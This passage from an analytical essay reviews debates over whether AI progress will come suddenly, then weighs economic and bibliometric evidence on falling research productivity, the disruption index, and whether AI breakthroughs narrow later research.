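Bensinger raised a more basic objection in the conversation with Christiano and colleagues. He compared two universes, one that contains an efficient algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning and one that doesn't, and saw no reason why ships or bridges should improve more suddenly in the first. He therefore doubted that the history of ships and bridges could help us judge whether such an algorithm exists.

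Shulman replied that past inventions are a sample of what people find when they look for improvements. In the technologies explored so far, including computer science, a few discoveries haven't accounted for most of the value when thousands or millions of people contribute. An algorithm that caused an unprecedented leap, with no worse version before it, would be an exception. He still expected progress to accelerate wildly as AI began to help with AI research, but he thought it would take a second miracle for such a leap to happen at the same time.

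Bensinger had himself suggested a possible link, that the world may be generally easy or hard to master, which would affect bridges and minds alike. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed and added another, the degree of competition between innovators.

Shulman's reply answers the question as Bensinger put it. The balls already drawn from an urn tell you what colour to expect next, even though they don't change it. The remaining question is whether AI comes from the same urn as other technologies. Yudkowsky compared predicting AI this way to standing near the dawn of humanity and measuring how high various species fly to work out whether one will ever leave the atmosphere. Bensinger thought thousands of examples from other technologies should count for much less than direct evidence about intelligence, such as how much humans have changed the world.

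Some of that evidence concerns AI's eventual importance, which isn't in dispute. Cotra pointed out that Christiano also expects AI to have an enormous impact. The historical record is relevant to whether AI will have that impact before anyone has seen a weaker version, but there is much less direct evidence on this question.

### Where Christiano and Yudkowsky part

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how strongly research groups tend to pursue the same approaches. Christiano expects speculative investment to grow as AI becomes more valuable, so that more of the forty-eight groups would start looking elsewhere. Yudkowsky expects most of them to keep doing work with predictable returns. Shulman said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if results on automated programming or the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition, suddenly departed from their trend because of a single discovery,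 without a large increase in computing power.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether the decisive work will happen in a crowded field. When Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming from the mainstream, Christiano said that "something like that is definitely a load-bearing assumption". In his view, the winning method need not already be the most profitable one. He thought a method would excite a great many people if it learned useful tasks with no more than four times as much data as the best alternative. He would count it as evidence against his view if an AI could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it was still small.

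Yudkowsky said that single models costing more than $50 billion would make the world feel a little more like Christiano's, and that $10 trillion models would make it feel much more so. His own view doesn't require a tiny team. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who took part in the discussion, asked whether a group with a budget of a few million dollars might overtake laboratories that spend over a billion. Yudkowsky said this was possible but not what he mainly expected, since recent advances had come from people with huge amounts of computing power. In the scenario he was drafting, a large laboratory publishes what looks like a 20 percent improvement, and it happens to make another project's method work for the first time.

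That scenario depends on their third disagreement, over whether usefulness has a threshold. Christiano thinks each improvement makes AI somewhat more useful, and that people adopt it and invest more as it improves. Yudkowsky expects general intelligence to start working, perhaps slowly at first, when enough pieces come together. Until then, he expects the incomplete versions to give investors little reason to care. Christiano said one clear sign of the world Yudkowsky expects would be an AI that could run a fully automated factory for building more factories, but that nobody was using or that had made very little difference to the economy.

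## Does each researcher achieve less as an industry grows?

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mainly from individual inventions. Economists have instead measured how much progress a given amount of research produces. In the best-known study, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen in nearly every case they examined, including breast cancer and corn.

They studied narrow cases because totals for a whole economy can mislead. Suppose a country doubles its researchers and also doubles the number of products they work on. Each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate, so research productivity hasn't changed. But anyone who divides the country's unchanged growth rate by the doubled number of researchers will wrongly conclude that research productivity has halved.

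### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

For chips, Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. The 18-fold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014 equals 6.8 percent a year, but its size depends on which research is counted. The fall is 8-fold if each firm's budget is counted only in proportion to the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26-fold with a broader count. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending.

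Crop yields grow much more slowly than chip density. Average American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5 percent a year. From 1969 to 2009, research effort on better seed rose 23-fold for corn, and research productivity fell 52-fold. For wheat, effort rose 6-fold and research productivity fell 12-fold. When research on pesticides and other crop protection is also counted, the falls are smaller, and research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3 percent a year.

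In medicine, the simplest measure of output is the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year. That number has shown very little trend since 1970. The drug industry's research effort rose 9-fold, and its productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but recovered to an overall fall of 5-fold by 2014.

New drugs vary widely in how many lives they save, so Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved as death rates from cancer and heart disease fell. They measured research effort by counting publications about each disease and, more narrowly, publications of clinical trials. In 1985 each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one year. But research productivity for cancer had risen from 1975 to the mid-1980s, so ideas in a young field may get easier to find before they get harder.

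The figures for individual firms cover a wider range of industries but are less convincing. Bloom and colleagues followed 469 publicly traded American firms across three decades and compared their sales growth with their research effort. Effort rose about 4-fold and research productivity fell 9-fold, although it rose at 12 percent of the firms. Part of the fall is probably because successful young firms usually grow quickly and then slow down, regardless of their research. Firms can also take sales from each other, so they could all do more research without their combined sales growing any faster.

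For the whole American economy, research output is measured by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is economic output per unit of labour and capital combined. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must double about every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same pace. A 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, found that research productivity has fallen outside the United States too.

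### Duplication and exhaustion

Research productivity could fall as an industry grows for two quite different reasons. Researchers may duplicate each other's work, or they may already have made the easier discoveries. One equation can include both:

growth rate of A = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is performance (density, in the case of chips), S is the number of effective researchers, and a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises growth by only 41 percent.

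The exponent β (beta) represents how quickly ideas run out, net of the better tools that earlier discoveries give researchers. Every time performance doubles, each researcher achieves 13 percent less if β is 0.2, and over 90 percent less if β is 3.4. The post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that people get better at finding ideas even as the ideas get harder to find, and that growth depends on the balance between the two. If the tools improve faster than the easy ideas run out, β is negative, as it is for cotton on the broader measure.

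Only λ concerns the number of people working at once. If λ is 1, a researcher achieves as much in a chip industry with 1,800 researchers as in one with 100, provided both have reached the same chip density. In that case, researchers in 2014 achieved less than those in 1971 because chips were already far denser, and they would have achieved just as little in a tiny industry with equally dense chips.

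Growth still matters in this case, because a large industry uses up the easy improvements sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this happened with chips, where demand grew so quickly that firms kept hiring researchers despite falling returns, and the hiring drove research productivity down. But if λ is 1, a small industry needs the same total number of researcher-years as a large one to get from the chip density of 1971 to that of 2014.

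With λ at 0.5, crowding reduces how much each researcher achieves. Four times as many researchers would make the same progress in half the time, using twice as many researcher-years. Research productivity falls over time with either value of λ, so the fall alone doesn't show that the industry's size caused it.

### What the chip figures imply

The equation also gives a way to compare progress with effort. If the number of researchers grows by some percentage a year, S^λ grows by λ times that percentage. Meanwhile A^(−β) shrinks by β times the growth rate of performance. For performance to grow steadily, the two must cancel, so

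growth of performance ÷ growth of effort = λ ÷ β

This ratio is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. When effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, cumulative effort doubles about as often as yearly effort, so the calculation can use either.

Chip density grew at about 35 percent a year and effort at about 7 percent, so r was about 5. (The 35 percent is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to growth of 41 percent from one year to the next, or a doubling every two years.) Counting doublings gives the same result. Density doubled 21 or 22 times in the 43 years after 1971, while effort rose 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. With the 8-fold estimate of the rise in effort, r would be about 7, and with the 26-fold estimate,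 between 4 and 5.

The 18-fold fall in research productivity looks less dramatic when divided among the more than 21 doublings of density over which it compounded. Each doubling took only about 15 percent more effort than the one before.

The rest of the economy did much worse. The table gives the estimates of β from Bloom and colleagues, and r on their assumption that λ is 1:

| Case | Fall in research productivity per year | Time to halve | β | r |
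|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6.8% | 10 years | 0.2 | 5 |
| Firms' sales | 11.1% | 6 years | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy | 5.3% | 13 years | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat (seed research) | 6.1% | 11 years | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Corn (seed research) | 9.9% | 7 years | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Research productivity fell slightly faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet a doubling of research effort came with a 32-fold rise in chip density and only a 23 percent rise in the economy's TFP. Each doubling of TFP took about ten times the research effort of the previous one. Dividing TFP growth (1.5 percent) by effort growth (4.3 percent) gives a slightly higher r of 0.35, because TFP growth wasn't quite steady. Both estimates are far below the r for chips. Whether r is above or below 1 also affects what would happen if AI systems took over AI research.

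The yearly fall in research productivity is therefore a poor guide to how quickly ideas are running out, because it depends on both how hard the next improvement is and how fast researchers are making improvements. Chips had the mildest exhaustion in the table, but their research productivity fell fairly rapidly because research effort and chip density both grew so fast.

We can also use the equation to estimate what would have happened without the hiring. If λ is 1 and chip firms had frozen their research effort in 1971, the growth rate of density would have halved after about 14 years. By then, density would have risen 32-fold instead of roughly 140-fold, too slowly to keep up with Moore's law.

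### Can anyone separate the two causes?

The chip record fixes r at about 5 but doesn't fix λ or β. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 gives the same ratio as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1, and both reproduce 43 years of steady doubling. They divide the 18-fold fall in research productivity very differently:

| Assumed λ | Fall due to duplication | Fall due to exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 18-fold |
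| 0.75 | 2.1-fold | 8.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.2-fold | 4.2-fold |

In each row, the two falls multiply to about 18. We can't choose between the rows from this record because research effort and density both grew steadily. We would need a period when the number of researchers changed suddenly while density hardly changed. If firms had doubled their research staff overnight, for example, the rate of progress would at first have doubled with a λ of 1, but risen by only 41 percent with a λ of 0.5.

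Bloom and colleagues chose a λ of 1 for their main results for several reasons. Duplication might be severe if an industry tried to double its research within a year, but milder if it expanded over decades. Economists disagree on the value of λ, and one has even considered values above 1, since a larger network of researchers might help each member. A lower λ would also change only the size of the decline in research productivity. Productivity would still fall in most of their cases even if they halved the growth of research effort, which they call an extreme adjustment.

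That defence is enough for their purpose of testing whether a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. It doesn't establish how much of the fall came from crowding, which we would need to know to say that an industry's size makes its researchers less productive.

### Does the unit decide the answer?

DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the paper, agreed that proportional gains were getting harder to achieve but asked why progress should be measured that way. For chips, the answer depends on the measure, because the proportional gain per researcher has fallen while the number of transistors added per researcher has risen.

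In a longer critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues add that the paper uses inconsistent units. It counts percentage gains for chips, crops and the economy but years of life for medicine. Of these, they say, only chip density has grown exponentially; crop yields and American TFP have risen roughly linearly. They also object to choosing the medical unit to fit the historical trend. If researchers pick whichever unit makes output look steady, research productivity will appear to fall whenever effort rises, however fast the field is progressing.

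Bloom and colleagues treated medicine differently because life expectancy normally seems to rise by steady additions. Since 1840, women's life expectancy in whichever country ranked highest has risen by a steady 2.4 years per decade. Guzey and colleagues reply that each extra year may be harder to add than the last, because the risk of dying rises steeply with age. Using a unit that gives later years much more weight, they calculate that medical research became 1.2 times as productive between 1975 and 2006.

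The objection is weaker outside chips and medicine. Research effort on corn seed rose 23-fold, so even if yields rose by the same number of bushels every year, each researcher added only about a twenty-third as many bushels in 2009 as in 1969. The same goes for TFP if it has grown in a straight line. Changing the unit removes the decline in research productivity only when the yearly additions grow at least as fast as research effort, and crop yields and the economy have grown much too slowly for that.

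Measuring the returns to research also avoids part of the dispute. Nobody has to decide what an idea is, or how much each one adds, to say that density doubled five times while effort doubled once.

Guzey and colleagues' second objection to the whole-economy result is that TFP is a terrible measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was 5 percent lower in 2019 than in 1970, though its income per person had doubled. Free services can also reduce measured output while helping users, as Wikipedia did when it largely replaced encyclopedias that people used to buy.

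These examples are persuasive about any single decade or country, but they weaken the long-run result less, because most of the 41-fold fall comes from the 23-fold rise in effort and less than a factor of two comes from slower TFP growth. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate would have had to rise 23-fold since the 1930s, which means that even a rate of 1 percent a year then would be 23 percent now. Free encyclopedias and search engines can't plausibly account for that much growth. But they could easily make the estimate of r for the economy wrong, because a modest error in TFP growth is large compared with 1.5 percent.

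### Who counts as a chip researcher?

The 18-fold figure for chips also depends on the count of researchers. Guzey and colleagues show how four adjustments could reverse it:

1. They remove research that has nothing to do with semiconductors, which reduces the rise in effort from 18-fold to 8-fold. This is the narrow estimate that Bloom and colleagues had already made.
2. They suppose that half of the remaining research went into other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors. That leaves a 4-fold rise.
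3. They suppose that the typical chip researcher is less able than in 1971, because the most talented people now go into software, and produces a quarter as many ideas. The rise disappears.
4. They suppose that the firms have become old and bureaucratic, so that the same idea takes twice as much work to find and put into production. Finding ideas would then have become twice as easy.

Guzey and colleagues offer this as a test of how fragile the number is, and say they find it implausible that doubling density takes no more researchers than it used to. In their third and boldest step, they assume that the typical researcher has slipped only from the top 0.25 percent of ability to the top 0.75 percent. They convert this drop into a 4-fold loss of ideas using a study of mathematically gifted young people, in which the very best were about six times as likely to hold a patent as those slightly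 below them. The chance of ever holding a patent is a rough substitute for the number of ideas a professional has over a career.

Average ability could also fall because an industry hires more researchers, since firms may tend to recruit the best ones first. This would lower λ even if no two researchers duplicated each other's work. Bloom and colleagues argue that their measure already allows for it, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to research spending. But this correction depends on how well wages reflect ability. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less able. Graduate pay, which they divide spending by, would then rise too slowly, and the measure would exaggerate the growth of research effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they divided spending by income per person instead.

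The first two of the four adjustments correct the count of people working on chip density, so they bear directly on whether a doubling takes more effort. The last two leave the count unchanged and give another reason why each researcher achieves less. If a company needs four times as many people because talent is scarcer, or twice as many because its managers are slow, it still has to pay them, so its gains have become more expensive even if the ideas are no harder to find.

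### Ideas and growth

A newer objection, from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), concerns what happens after the research. The paper studies the patents of American firms over 45 years and divides the path from research to growth into two stages. Firms first turn research into ideas, which the paper measures by patents, and then turn those ideas into growth.

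The first stage shows no general decline. Firms now get more patents from each unit of research on average, and a given percentage increase in research goes with at least as large a percentage increase in patents as it used to. Firms whose patents grow faster still tend to have faster growth in output per worker. But the growth that patents don't account for has declined, so a firm's output per worker would now typically grow more slowly than that of a firm with the same growth in patents forty years ago.

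The magazine Asterisk gives figures from a 2025 version of the study. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending was about 50 percent higher than in 1977, although the ratio varies so much that the increase is uncertain. Firms might simply be patenting more trivial inventions, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. Yet the average patent had become less valuable, judging by how much a firm's share price moved when the firm received one.

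Asterisk concludes that markets are at fault. It cites work by Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity was growing as fast as before but that less productive firms had gained market share. In agriculture, for example, yields would stagnate if plant breeders produced better seed every year but farmers kept planting the old kind because they didn't know about the new seed or were wary of the risk.

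This is a problem for the results on crops, firms and the whole economy. The crop figures are average yields on actual farms, and the firm figures are mostly sales, so in both cases customers have to adopt an invention before it counts. Chip density is measured the same way however well a chip sells, so poor markets can't easily explain why doubling it came to take 18 times the research effort. Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas, since a firm can file more of them for the same invention if it expects them to be useful against competitors.

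Competition could also lower research productivity if established firms increasingly use research to defend their market position, a possibility Bloom and colleagues mention. Such firms may produce many patents without improving their products much. That would fit both the findings of Fort and colleagues and the fall in research productivity, and the cause would be the industry's maturity rather than a shortage of new ideas.

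Economists haven't settled the matter. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, note that critics have challenged the alternative explanations too. The case that gains require more research effort is fairly strong, especially for chips, but the case for any single cause is much weaker.

### Old fields and new ones

The narrow cases all concern technologies that were already established when the data began. Guzey and colleagues point out that economists studying computing a century or two earlier would have had to look at mechanical gears, relays or vacuum tubes. They might have found steeply diminishing returns in each and missed the transistor. In an interview that the critique quotes, Nicholas Bloom himself said it was "pretty obvious" that progress in individual areas would slow down, and that the question was whether enough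 new fields appear to make up for it.

Bloom and colleagues use the whole-economy figures to address that question, because these include gains from new industries as well as old ones. They acknowledge that the figures don't rule out that inventing new kinds of product is as productive as ever. This could be true if the number of people doing it has stayed constant and all the extra researchers have gone into improving existing products. They think this unlikely, because it is hard to see why no additional researchers in a growing country would pursue such good opportunities.

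A possible reason is that, as Yudkowsky claims, employers mostly pay for predictable research. If every newcomer joined the shared approach, the industry's research productivity would fall steadily as that approach ran out of easy improvements, while an unexplored approach would remain as easy to improve as ever. We can't use the equation to estimate how often that happens, because it describes smooth growth along a single measure and has no term for a change of method.

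## Do larger scientific fields produce fewer breakthroughs?

When a field adopts a new method or a new central idea, its researchers start to cite different papers. Chu and Evans (2021) used these shifts in citations to test whether such changes become rarer as fields grow, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*. They analysed 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. Their database sorts papers into 241 subjects, such as oncology and applied physics, and they measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

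One study ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each field for a given year and compared the ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the old order did not help predict the new one. The correlation was typically 0.25 in fields that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields that published 100,000.

The most-cited papers also received a larger share of citations as fields grew. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent of its papers received 8.6 percent of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent, and the share going to the less-cited half fell from 44 percent to just over 20 percent.

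Chu and Evans attribute the shortage of breakthroughs in large fields to the number of new papers. Researchers with too much to read stop judging each paper on its merits and instead consider how it relates to famous ones. Journals become less likely to publish papers that are hard to place, so authors learn to stay close to well-known work. New ideas also interfere with one another when they arrive too quickly, much like sand falling on a pile. When grains fall one at a time, a single grain can sometimes start an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, they cause many small slides that disrupt one another.

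Part of the stability may be statistical. If a paper averages 10 citations a year, its count will vary by about 3 from year to year by chance, which could easily change its rank. If it averages 1,000, its count will vary by about 32, or 3 percent. The rankings would therefore be steadier in large fields even if researchers there read the same way as researchers in smaller ones.

Large fields also tend to be older. Chu and Evans controlled for calendar year and lasting differences between subjects in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by only 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Comparing small and large fields without the controls gives about 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so most of the 0.25 probably comes from something other than growth.

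In electrical engineering, the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to cite a paper from the top 1 percent when the field was ten times larger. This supports the idea of overload, because individual authors changed their habits as the field grew, but the change is small.

A field can advance even when its list of most-cited papers stays the same, as Chu and Evans admit. In molecular biology, the same paper has been the most cited every year since 1982. It describes how to measure the amount of protein in a sample, and biologists kept citing it while they transformed the rest of the field.

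### The disruption index

Chu and Evans also used the disruption index, a score for whether a paper replaces the work it was built on. To calculate it, one collects the later papers, often those from the next five years, that cite either the paper or anything in its reference list. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. Then

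disruption index = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a paper about batteries has two references, and ten later papers cite the battery paper, its references or both:

| Case | F | B | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most later authors drop the older work | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| The same, but ten more papers cite only the references | 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Most later authors still cite the older work | 1 | 5 | 4 | −0.4 |
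| The same, but the database has lost the reference list | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first and third cases show how the index should work. The other two show how a score can change when nothing about the battery paper has changed.

Chu and Evans found that 49 percent of papers had a positive score in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13 percent in fields publishing 100,000. They also calculated how many papers in each field ranked among the most disruptive 5 percent overall:

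| Papers published per year | Share that is highly disruptive | Number that is highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column follows from the other two. The largest fields produced a hundred times as many papers as the small ones, but about seven times as many highly disruptive papers. If the index identifies breakthroughs, larger fields have fewer of them per paper but more per year. At this rate, doubling the number of papers raises the number of highly disruptive ones by about a third, the same effect as a λ of about 0.4 in the earlier equation for duplication. But papers are a poor measure of effort, since researchers can publish the same work in smaller pieces.

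### Has science really become less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that average disruption scores had fallen steeply among the 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents they scored. The papers dated from 1945 to 2010 (Curry and Waltman, *Disruption eruption*, 2026). INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of a fast-growing literature. That is compatible with *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), which found that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology.

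The most damaging criticism concerns missing references. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports that 972,161 of the papers had a perfect score of 1. A bug in the plotting software left these papers out of the charts of the score distribution, but the averages included them. In a similar open database, 97 percent of the papers with perfect scores seemed to have no references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of these and found that 93 did have references that the database had not recorded. Records have improved over time, so false perfect scores have become rarer, which has lowered the average. When they removed all the perfect scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank for patents.

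*Nature* published a version of this critique on 12 August 2026, along with a reply. The critique's title now says only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline, a milder claim than the 2024 title. But the critics' university, VUB in Brussels, quotes the leader of the research as saying that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected. He added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

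Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, removed every paper without references from the data used by their critics, Holst and colleagues. The average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the entries they could check in the critics' database weren't research. The database included 456 *For Dummies* guides and dozens of children's books, which cite nothing. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, 48 were also in the database behind the original study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

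Both sides can be partly right because disruption scores are close together. On Park and colleagues' figures, adding 0.082 to a middle-ranking paper's score would lift it to the 93rd percentile, so a fall that is hardly visible in a chart of average scores can look large in percentiles. They also point out that 0.082 is nearly the difference between the scores of an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. That could also be a reason to doubt the index, since the difference is less than a twentieth of the index's range.

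Longer reference lists are a separate problem. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) cites an estimate that the number of citations in science grows by about 5 percent a year, doubling every 14 years. When authors list more references, they are more likely to cite older work alongside a new paper, which raises B. R rises too, and *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) highlights how much it has grown. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) re-analysed the trend with this in mind and, according to The Economist, found that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015.

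Both sides have used shuffled data to test the decline. Shuffling reassigns citations at random but keeps each paper's number of references and citations, so any trend that remains can't come from researchers' choices about what to cite. Holst and colleagues found almost the same decline in the shuffled data as in the real data. Park and colleagues replied that shuffling preserves R. When they removed R from the formula, the decline disappeared from the shuffled data but remained in the real data.

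This reply doesn't rule out an effect of longer reference lists. In shuffled data, hardly any later papers cite both a paper and its references, so B is close to zero and the score without R is always about 1, whether or not longer lists lower the real scores.

Park and colleagues also cite nearly 100 studies that found a decline, listed in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), which they wrote with two co-authors. One study covers physics from 1893 to 2010, and another covers radiology from 1954 to 2014. Many use versions of the same index and may share its faults, but others rely on the wording of documents or on how often new firms displace old ones. Several found that disruption was rising in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. The result for AI suggests that size alone does not suppress disruption, because a field that large should otherwise be one of the worst cases.

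The index also misranks some famous discoveries. In November 1974 two teams announced the same new particle in the same issue of a journal, and each team's paper cited the other's. Later physicists cited both papers, so the formula counted each as a development of the other. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption*, reports that this moved both papers from the top few percent of the index to the bottom 1 percent. A newer measure, which compares the research a paper draws on with the research it inspires across the whole citation network, placed both in the top 7 percent.

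In August 2026, The Economist concluded that the question was still open. By late October, *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026) reported signs of a possible compromise, but nobody had fully resolved the dispute.

### Training, ageing and teams

Even if the decline is real, crowding may not be the cause. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that scientists face a growing burden of knowledge. Castellacci and colleagues describe this burden as having to absorb more before contributing anything new. Researchers can respond by training for longer, or by learning a smaller part of the field and working in larger teams.

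Suppose a scientist starts training at 22 and retires at 65. Five years of training leave 38 years for research, while twelve years leave 31, or 18 percent fewer. If she learns only a third of the field instead of training longer, she will need two colleagues for any project that draws on all of it, and they will spend some of their time explaining things to each other.

The burden depends on how much is already known in a field, not on how many people work in it, so it belongs with β, the exhaustion of ideas, in the earlier equation.

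Ageing is another possible cause. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* describes a 2026 study of 12.5 million scientists by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and colleagues. They found that scientists produce less disruptive work as they get older, and that the paper a scientist cites most often usually dates from early in their career. After American universities stopped making academics retire at 70, Americans began to cite older papers relative to their British peers. If ageing is the cause, growth should make a field more disruptive by bringing in many young people, at least until they age. Larrègue and Gingras object in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) that the study's conclusions all depend on the disputed index.

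The best-known claim about team size is based on the same index. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported that large teams tend to develop existing ideas while small teams disrupt them. Their data covered 60 years, during which teams grew and reference lists lengthened. A paper by ten people is therefore likely to be more recent than a paper by two, and may score lower for that reason alone. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* raises this problem, and Petersen and colleagues found discrepancies in the team-size result as well as in the trend over time. The problem also affects Chu and Evans's work, because they took their disruption scores from Wu's data.

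Even a reliable correlation between team size and disruption wouldn't prove that large teams suppress new ideas. Researchers may assemble a team of fifty because they already know what they want to build and need help building it.

### Computer science since 2017

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied computer science, which has recently grown very quickly. They picked out the ten most prominent keywords in the abstract of each of 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025, and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally attention was spread across the keywords. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all appearances.

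The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, when researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose to 0.33 within eight years, while AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40 percent to over 55 percent.

Lu and colleagues also recorded 918,862 times that a researcher's main subject changed between AI, computer systems and theory, and 54 percent of these moves were into AI. The moves date from 1990 onward, so the total doesn't show a surge after 2017. Many researchers also moved out of AI, but those moves made up at most 46 percent of the total, so AI had a net gain of at least 70,000 moves. It had a net gain every year. But "AI" here includes fuzzy logic, Bayesian statistics and robot path planning, so a researcher who moved into AI didn't necessarily join the most popular approach.

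Peer reviewers' average confidence in their own judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. This fits Chu and Evans's account of overload, although nearly all the reviews from before 2021 come from a single conference.

### Counting new ideas

To see whether the field was running out of ideas, Lu and colleagues treated each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. They counted a noun as new the first time it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard.

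The share of new nouns jumped around 2012, with AlexNet, and again around 2017, with the Transformer, and fell after each jump. Each breakthrough also raised the level towards which the number of nouns in active use was heading, but the number later dropped below that level, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. After large language models arrived, the number began to bend downwards before it had reached the new level.

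Lu and colleagues conclude that a breakthrough can reduce the variety of research that would have led to the next one. If they are right, a bigger success draws in more of the people who might have made the next breakthrough. In most theories of growth, only the number of researchers matters. In this account, as in the earlier model of fifty groups, it also matters how many of them work on the same thing.

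Lu and colleagues repeated the count for structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, using papers from 2010 to 2025. The number of new nouns rose as cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, became precise enough to show individual atoms. It was already falling when a journal named the technique method of the year in late 2015. A second, weaker rise began in late 2018, when DeepMind's structure-prediction program AlphaFold first competed. A third began in 2024, and Lu and colleagues can only guess at the reason. Cryo-electron microscopy came out of academic laboratories, so the cycle doesn't seem to depend on large companies.

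This evidence has limits because nouns are a crude measure of ideas. "Attention" was an ordinary word in computer science long before it became the name of the Transformer's central technique, so its new meaning wouldn't count as a new idea. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases, which strengthens the evidence, but a field can also make a lot of progress while it settles on a common vocabulary.

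The evidence that the cycles are becoming more severe is weaker still. Lu and colleagues fitted each cycle with a curve that has six adjustable parameters and can pass close to almost any six points. The cycle from 2012 to 2017 contains at most six yearly counts. They acknowledge that the period after 2022 is too short for a definite claim. Their data end in December 2025, so a noun that first appeared that year can't have met the two-year standard yet.

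The studies in this area are also less independent than they look, because James Evans co-wrote the papers on field size, team size, ageing scientists and the exhaustion of AI breakthroughs.

AI may also be narrowing research outside computer science. Castellacci and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Hao and others of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. But AI adoption reduced the range of topics that scientists studied by 4.6 percent, as they moved towards areas with plenty of data. Individual scientists therefore have a strong incentive to do the same, even if science as a whole loses some variety.

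### Citations and performance

None of these studies measures how well a technology works. Lu and colleagues describe each of AI's three breakthroughs as more capable than the last, so by their account AI kept improving while its researchers' attention narrowed. They accept that concentrating on one approach can be efficient, but they worry that too little variety will be left when that approach stops producing improvements.

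A paper that reports a large performance gain can easily have a low disruption score. Suppose a laboratory halves the cost of training a model by combining three known techniques. Later papers will probably cite the laboratory's paper together with the papers on those techniques, which would make its score negative. Another paper could introduce a new term and score close to 1 without improving performance at all.

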